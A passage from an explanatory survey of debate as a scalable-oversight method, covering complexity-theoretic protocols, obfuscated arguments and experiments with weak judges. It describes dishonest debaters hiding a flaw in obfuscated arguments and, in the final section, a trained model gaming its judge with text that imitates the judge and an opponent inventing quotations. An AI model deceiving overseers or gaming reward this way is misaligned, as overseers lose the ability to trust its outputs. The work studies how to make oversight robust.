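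Under their theorem for random answers, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge asks a number of questions proportional to K². Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable. The number of questions is constant only if K does not grow with the length of the computation, T. If K is proportional to the square root of T or larger, the bound does not guarantee any saving over checking every step.

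Even a constant number of queries can be impractically large. With the protocol's stated constants and K = 1, the judge would put the disputed question to people about 20 million times. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this number, but the proof requires distinguishing probabilities that a few people's answers could not tell apart.

The theorem covers inconsistent judges but does not protect against consistently mistaken ones. It defines the correct answer as the one the full computation would usually give with this oracle. If most people make the same mistake about one kind of contract clause, the debate will reliably reproduce the conclusion they would have reached after reading the whole contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

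### How much must the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read from the input and the debate. The debaters again have unlimited computing power. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3, so for a circuit with about a million gates the judge reads 23 bits.

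If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any debate. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits. A judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra fixed information for each input length.

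The paper's conclusion gives around 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem's complexity. That figure matches the lower bound, but the upper bound depends on the circuit's size and is 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates. Both numbers are small, so reading time is not the main obstacle for a judge whose debaters can find every error. However, they count bits read, and asking a person one question about a contract clause may take far more effort than reading one bit.

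Debaters with limited time may be unable to find every error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for arguments that can withstand small errors in their parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a protocol in which the challenger, Bob, doesn't need to know which part of the argument is false. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for her to split again. After d rounds, the judge decides a single subclaim.

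Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of those 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single lie could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as one in 50.

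Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. ρ is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers, and 50 when she claims 50 papers. With the best choice of probabilities, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false subclaim in each round, so one run of a debate of d rounds has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false claim. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024, and about 3,070 runs would catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. A full search would examine 99^5 subclaims, about 9.5 billion.

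An honest Alice wins every run, so honesty is her best strategy whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues also prove that if every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. This lower bound counts Bob's queries to the oracle as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, which needs only a constant number of questions to the judge. That protocol could settle the five-round example with one question to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion subclaims.

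A verifier can also use few oracle queries with a single prover if the computation tolerates enough wrong oracle answers. In one protocol in *How to Avoid Debate*, the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε when the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. This protocol is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time.

Li and colleagues' protocol also requires a very accurate judge, because it treats one lost run as proof that Alice lied. If the judge wrongly rejected a true subclaim one time in a hundred, at random, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of 3,070 runs. She would have at least a 95 percent chance of winning them all only if the judge made this mistake no more than about once in 60,000 decisions.

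## Arguments whose flaw no one can locate

In a debate, a weak judge can settle a long argument because the honest debater points out the false step. If the honest debater can't find that step, the judge's ability to check it helps little. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose.

### How the problem arose in human debates

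In tests of debate, human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. The problems included ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument carefully but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

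The researchers changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To address this, the researchers added cross-examination, which let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. But they found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

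The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a subclaim that would support the false answer and has about a 50 percent chance of being true. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

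She can split each claim again with another uncertain statement. For example, she replaces "A is true" with "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' holds, then A". After splitting both claims, she has four, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

Factoring gives a more familiar example. Alice argues that a very large number is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some value X and none from X upwards. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number is not prime without revealing a factor. He then knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but he has no known fast way to reliably tell which. If he had one, he could find a factor quickly by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of this size.

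Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that a factor is hard to find even when one exists, while an error in his short proof would be easy to find. They worried more about the physics arguments, which they saw no comparable way to discredit. They believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But they published examples rather than success rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

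### One false claim among a thousand

Suppose Alice supports her answer with 1,000 subclaims, all of which must be true. The judge can check any subclaim perfectly but has time for only one. Alice's argument could be an obfuscated argument for a false answer, or an honest argument that a dishonest Bob merely doubts.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's position | All 1,000 subclaims are true | All 1,000 subclaims are true |
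| Bob's position | At least one is false, but I don't know which | At least one is false, but I don't know which |
| Chance that the checked subclaim is true | 99.9% | 100% |

If an obfuscated argument has n subclaims and one error, a judge who checks one subclaim at random has a 1/n chance of finding the error. With 1,000 subclaims, that chance is 1 in 1,000, and the judge would have to check 950 different subclaims to have a 95 percent chance of finding the error.

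If half of such arguments are obfuscated, passing one check raises the probability that Alice is right from 50 percent to 50.025 percent. A judge who accepts every argument that passes will accept 99.9 percent of the obfuscated ones, while a judge who always sides with the doubter will reject every honest one. The first judge's rule has a total error of 0.999, so it is barely valid by Hammond and Adam-Day's definition.

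Unlike the prover in the ten-step example, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so even a full account of what she knows would not reveal it. Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob honestly gives each subclaim a 99.9 percent chance of being true and Alice says 100 percent, her overconfidence lowers her score under Brier's scoring rule by only one millionth of a point on average.

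Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this version may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own version is short. A debate that explores only part of the long version again depends on someone knowing where to look for the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for problems in MA when the debaters are limited to polynomial time. These are problems whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a randomized verifier can check in polynomial time. The PSPACE result was much stronger, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

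### Making Bob estimate instead of search

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them. Alice must then find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim.

With a single split, Bob always receives the negative of Alice's payment, and the number r is less than 1.

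1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability p that the correct answer is "yes". A random draw turns p into "yes" or "no", and Alice earns r² if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low or too high and lists her subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, and a random draw from those probabilities determines whether the main claim comes out true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns r × (outcome − p). If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount.
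3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. The judge decides the subclaim, and Alice is paid by the same formula as in step 2, but without the factor r.

In a longer debate, Alice keeps splitting the subclaim she picks, and the possible payment grows by a factor of 1/r at each stage. Bob can also make his probability for one subclaim depend on the answers to earlier ones, which lets him express the belief that exactly one is false.

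This example uses the obfuscated argument with 1,000 subclaims and r = 1/4. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. Alice earns nothing in step 1. In step 2, the draw always includes one false subclaim, so the main claim comes out false, as Bob predicted. In step 3, Bob's overall probability that any given subclaim is true is 0.999. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other one, for an average of zero. She would have earned 0.0625 in step 1 by answering the main question correctly, so Bob has made the lie unprofitable without finding the flaw.

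### The equilibrium theorem

The judge's payment rule is fixed before play begins. Alice then commits to a strategy, and Bob responds to it. This order doesn't create the flood-the-zone problem of the 2021 game, because Alice can't influence the rule.

For questions of length n, the main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts.

- **Completeness:** on nearly all questions, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever Bob does. This requires that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable, a condition explained below.
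- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average payment to P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.

A second theorem combines these results. If the conditions for completeness hold on all but a very small share of questions, Alice answers more than a 1 − 4ε share of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with her as leader. (The printed proof only establishes 1 − 5ε.) Unlike the 2021 theorem, this one assumes that the judge decides the final subclaims correctly and places the remaining conditions on Alice and her arguments.

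The protocol also gives a stronger training signal than a debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random. If the full argument has n^c steps and a single flaw, random picking may find the flaw only once in n^c debates, while the protocol creates a reward difference of about 1/n. With n = 1,000 and c = 3, the signal is about one in a thousand instead of one in a billion.

To prove soundness, the paper constructs Bob by repeated correction. Whenever Alice can, on average, tell his probabilities from the truth, the construction adjusts them to remove her advantage. This takes few corrections, so Bob needs a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure on questions too hard to solve. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to train him.

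"Limited" is also accurate only if each split has a small number of subclaims. The theorem's bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2^(2q) for q subclaims, which has 60 digits when q is 99. Bob may be able to be far smaller in practice, as he was for the simple obfuscated argument, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Stability, and an argument that lacks it

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only limited error in its conclusion. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion can be off by at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

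The paper's main text and its proofs define ρ differently. The main text limits Bob's error on each subclaim given the earlier answers, and requires the error in the conclusion to shrink by half. The proofs limit only the overall error on each subclaim, so Bob's errors can occur together. For example, he could assign probability ε to all the supporting evidence being false at once. The conclusion would then also be off by ε, so ρ can't be less than 1 under this definition. The proofs set r = 1/ρ, and their version of ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol.

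The example of 99 published papers shows why an honest Alice needs stability. Alice knows which papers support her claim. The designer sets r = 1/4 to match the ρ of about 4 for 66 supporting papers. The table lists what Alice earns when she answers truthfully.

| Bob's strategy | 66 papers support the claim | 50 papers support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
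| Calls the claim false but tells the truth about the papers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls the claim false and spreads just enough doubt over the papers | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In the first column, lying costs Bob money. To make his estimates consistent with a false conclusion, he has to say that 17 of the 66 supporting papers, chosen at random, don't support the claim. His probability for each paper is then off by about 0.26, and Alice collects that amount when the judge checks a paper.

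With 50 supporting papers, Bob only has to say that one of them fails to support the claim and that he doesn't know which. Each probability is off by 0.02, so Alice earns only 0.02 even though she is right about everything. Her argument is unstable for the chosen r, and Bob does better by lying than by telling the truth.

Setting r = 1/50 would make lying unprofitable for Bob again, but would also make the reward for honesty tiny. With five splits, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns r^6, which is about 0.0002 for r = 1/4 and less than one ten-billionth for r = 1/50.

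Ordinary step-by-step proofs have this problem. Suppose Alice repeatedly splits a computation into two halves, both of which must be correct. If each half is wrong with probability ε, the whole can be wrong with probability 2ε, so ρ is 2. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 splits, and the honest reward is 2^−21, or about one in two million, so the protocol saves almost nothing over searching every step.

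### Is stability needed only for usefulness?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* claims that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The soundness result supports this in a limited sense, since Bob can keep Alice's reward low when she lies, even if her argument is unstable. But the theorem that Alice tells the truth in equilibrium requires stability. If the true argument is unstable, Alice may get little more reward for honesty than for lying, and training may not favour the truth.

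Safety in that case depends on what the designer does with the answers. The paper suggests checking Alice's average earnings after training, because high earnings imply that most of her answers are correct. If her earnings are low, the designer can refuse to rely on her. The designer then goes without an answer to an unstable problem instead of trusting a false one.

This safeguard works only if Bob plays close to his best reply. If training produces a weak Bob, a dishonest Alice can earn as much as an honest one would. The result also holds only on average, so if Alice earns 95 percent of the maximum and η is negligible, up to 5 percent of her answers can still be wrong, possibly including the ones that matter most.

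If the designer makes an argument stable by adding evidence, safety also requires that the errors in that evidence be independent. The paper's method replaces each question to the judge with several questions about separate pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If five independent pieces are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. But all five may rely on the same dataset and fail together when it is faulty, which would make the majority wrong 10 percent of the time. The debate could then reward Alice for defending a false conclusion. According to the paper, the method needs independence for safety, and the protocol doesn't check for it. The paper also leaves open how to handle systematic errors in human judgement and subclaims that Alice uses to hide information.

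### What remains after the 2026 follow-up

The protocol from Li and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, with soundness for each individual question rather than only on average over many. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best reply can also depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. In the newer protocol, he can work out how often to pick each subclaim from Alice's stated answers, without first learning how she tends to lie. Neither debater then needs to adapt to the other's strategy. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training more stable, though their results are theoretical.

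Neither protocol solves Barnes and Christiano's original problem of telling an obfuscated argument from an equally fragile honest one. Prover-estimator debate can leave an honest Alice with almost no reward for a fragile argument, and in Li and colleagues' protocol she can lose outright. These outcomes are acceptable if most true claims also have stable arguments, but nobody has established how often they do.

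Given Li and colleagues' lower bound, a better protocol would need more than yes-or-no answers from a black-box judge. It could try to show that the debaters would have found an error if there were one, as Bob could for his short proof about the large number. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report suggested a second debate on whether they would have found it. But an expert may distrust an argument because it takes a needlessly messy route, and may know this only from having solved many similar problems. That experience is hard to break down into steps a judge can check.

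## Debate experiments that vary the strength of the judge

The debate theorems assume a judge who nearly always decides the final question correctly. Researchers can test weaker judges by showing the same debates to language models of different ability. In many of these experiments, they assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy equals the share of debates that the honest debater wins.

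Experiments that vary the judge's strength usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers typically give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time.

Most researchers prompt existing models to debate instead of training them. Their experiments measure how well the judge evaluates the arguments those models already write. They don't show an equilibrium, because debaters would normally need long training against the judge to reach one.

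### A judge who cannot read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) limited what the judge could see. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

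| Judge | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the model judge lost by not seeing the story.

Khan and colleagues also gave the same debates to three model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at every level of debater skill. The honest side's advantage therefore grew with the judge's ability, even though all three judges were missing the same information.

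To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where a more persuasive adviser got wrong answers accepted more often. The researchers consider this weak evidence that debaters playing optimally would reveal the truth. But they selected among arguments the models could already write and didn't train the models to win. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars.

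### Missing information and missing ability

A verified quotation can give the judge a fact it lacked. If the question is whether the captain left the ship, a sentence from the story may settle it, and the judge only has to understand that sentence. In a maths problem, the judge may already have all the information and still be unable to tell whether one line follows from another, so quoting the line again doesn't help. A debater can split the step into smaller ones, but the judge must still be able to check those.

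In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of weakness on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and adviser. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5, the less capable Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5, and Google's small Gemma 7B.

On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the article. Gemma was no more accurate with debate than alone, so even verified quotations do little to help a judge that cannot draw the right conclusion from them. All four judges were most accurate when they could read the article.

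In five text tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
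| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. This would mean debate helps judges in a middle range of ability, but the evidence for that range is one modest gain and one null result. The researchers also suspect that ordinary training had prepared the judges more for answering questions than for judging debates.

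Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser must argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the researchers also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent also argued, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the correct ones.

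None of the players had trained for the game. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters' training has converged.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train debaters, teaching them to prefer arguments that the judge found more convincing. They again used QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. This supports the prediction that Khan and colleagues drew from selecting arguments, but only for a judge who lacks information. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that the debaters had no better strategies left.

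### Measuring the gap between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the overseer's chance of success changes with the difference in ability. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as its opponent, using the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

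1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer has an even chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 64 percent chance when its rating is 100 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

In debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with model capability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on QuALITY and on a logic task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges' ratings were mostly flat too, so a more capable judge had little advantage.

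The flat debater rating suggests that a judge need not improve to keep up with stronger debaters. The researchers expected a flat rating because debate is adversarial, so when both sides improve together, a better liar also faces a better opponent. The result therefore gives little assurance when the liar's opponent is weaker or helps it deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues name such collusion as a limitation.

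They also calculated the chance of success if people used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then used that model to oversee the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps with an 80 percent chance each, for example, would all succeed only 51 percent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent with debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent with three other oversight games. The chance was lower for larger gaps.

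These estimates assume that the fitted relationships between general ability and success also hold for the stronger models. They come from prompted models, so training a debater against a particular judge could change the slopes as well as the ratings.

### A critic the judge can use

A judge's general ability may matter less than whether it checks the debaters' claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so it never had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong.

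The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge's score in the table is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it verified the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score from adding a critic | Verdicts with verification: consultancy, debate |
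|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67%, 53% |

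The first Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, though it was still significant.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarize the objections rather than test them. In those pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so the experiment cannot show which condition mattered more.

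*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' summary of the work, describes a capability threshold for the judge. The table fits this for code, where only the strongest of the three judges benefited. But Gemini 3 Flash benefited on logic puzzles even though it solved only one in eight of them alone. A judge can therefore be strong enough to check an objection to an answer even when it is much too weak to find the answer itself. Any threshold is tentative because there are only five pairs.

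Almost all of the gain from debate came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. All the models were prompted rather than trained to debate, so the critics had not learned to exploit a judge that only repeats objections.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found larger gains from debate for people than for most model judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, and recorded the judges' answers before and after each debate. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

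Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate (p = 0.028), but was near 50 percent after consultancy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change just short of statistical significance. Most other model judges had no gain comparable to GPT-5.2's.

These results don't show that people are better judges than the models. People started below chance, so even random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already answered most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also tried to strengthen the judge by combining several judges. Weighted voting raised accuracy among people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method of combining model judges gave a significant gain. Carro and colleagues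 did not train the debaters either.

### Putting pressure on the judge

The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the pressure that training puts on a judge, without training any models, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player picked its most successful message from a random sample.

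On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best reduced the share of correct solutions, because the judge preferred some wrong ones. Adding a critic prevented this drop. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on these problems but lowered it on formal maths proofs. Arcadia Alignment saw broadly similar patterns with three judges, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen3.6-35B. Using the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference.

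With enough selection, this method would find the best play within the sampled debates, but it would miss strategies that the untrained model never produces. The main analysis also covered only 28 questions, because each required 52,500 calls to the debater model.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an equilibrium in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training the players with reinforcement learning. One player, Alice, solved a maths problem, and the other, Bob, argued that her solution was wrong. The same model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each debate eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. The researchers did not train the judge, unlike the verifiers in legibility training.

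| What determined Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Known correct answer | 77.3% |

The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 60 percent of the way through, almost all her solutions contained text that imitated the judge or Bob. With Bob present, her accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same.

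The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to exploit this judge sooner. Bob's critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With her reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the standard judge without a reply. Her reply had given no advantage with the standard judge, which suggests that longer debates help weaker judges more.

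But the longer debate did not make the players honest. When the judge was weakened, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with accusations and capital letters. Her answers could stay accurate even though both players tried to mislead the judge in the argument that followed.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether play had settled by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. With the standard judge, later versions of Bob stopped doing consistently better than earlier ones after about 25 percent of training, and later versions of Alice did so after about 40 percent. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which each player kept beating the other's latest strategy.

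This is evidence that one training run reached a plateau, which is weaker than evidence of an equilibrium. A new opponent trained against the final players might find a better strategy. The researchers don't report training such an opponent in the experiment with the weakened judge, whose performance was still declining as training went on.

The plateau also depended on a 100-word limit for Bob. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think that the players will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The limit protects the judge from long, misleading critiques, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

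In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to train Bob on fixed solutions. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy for Bob to learn from.
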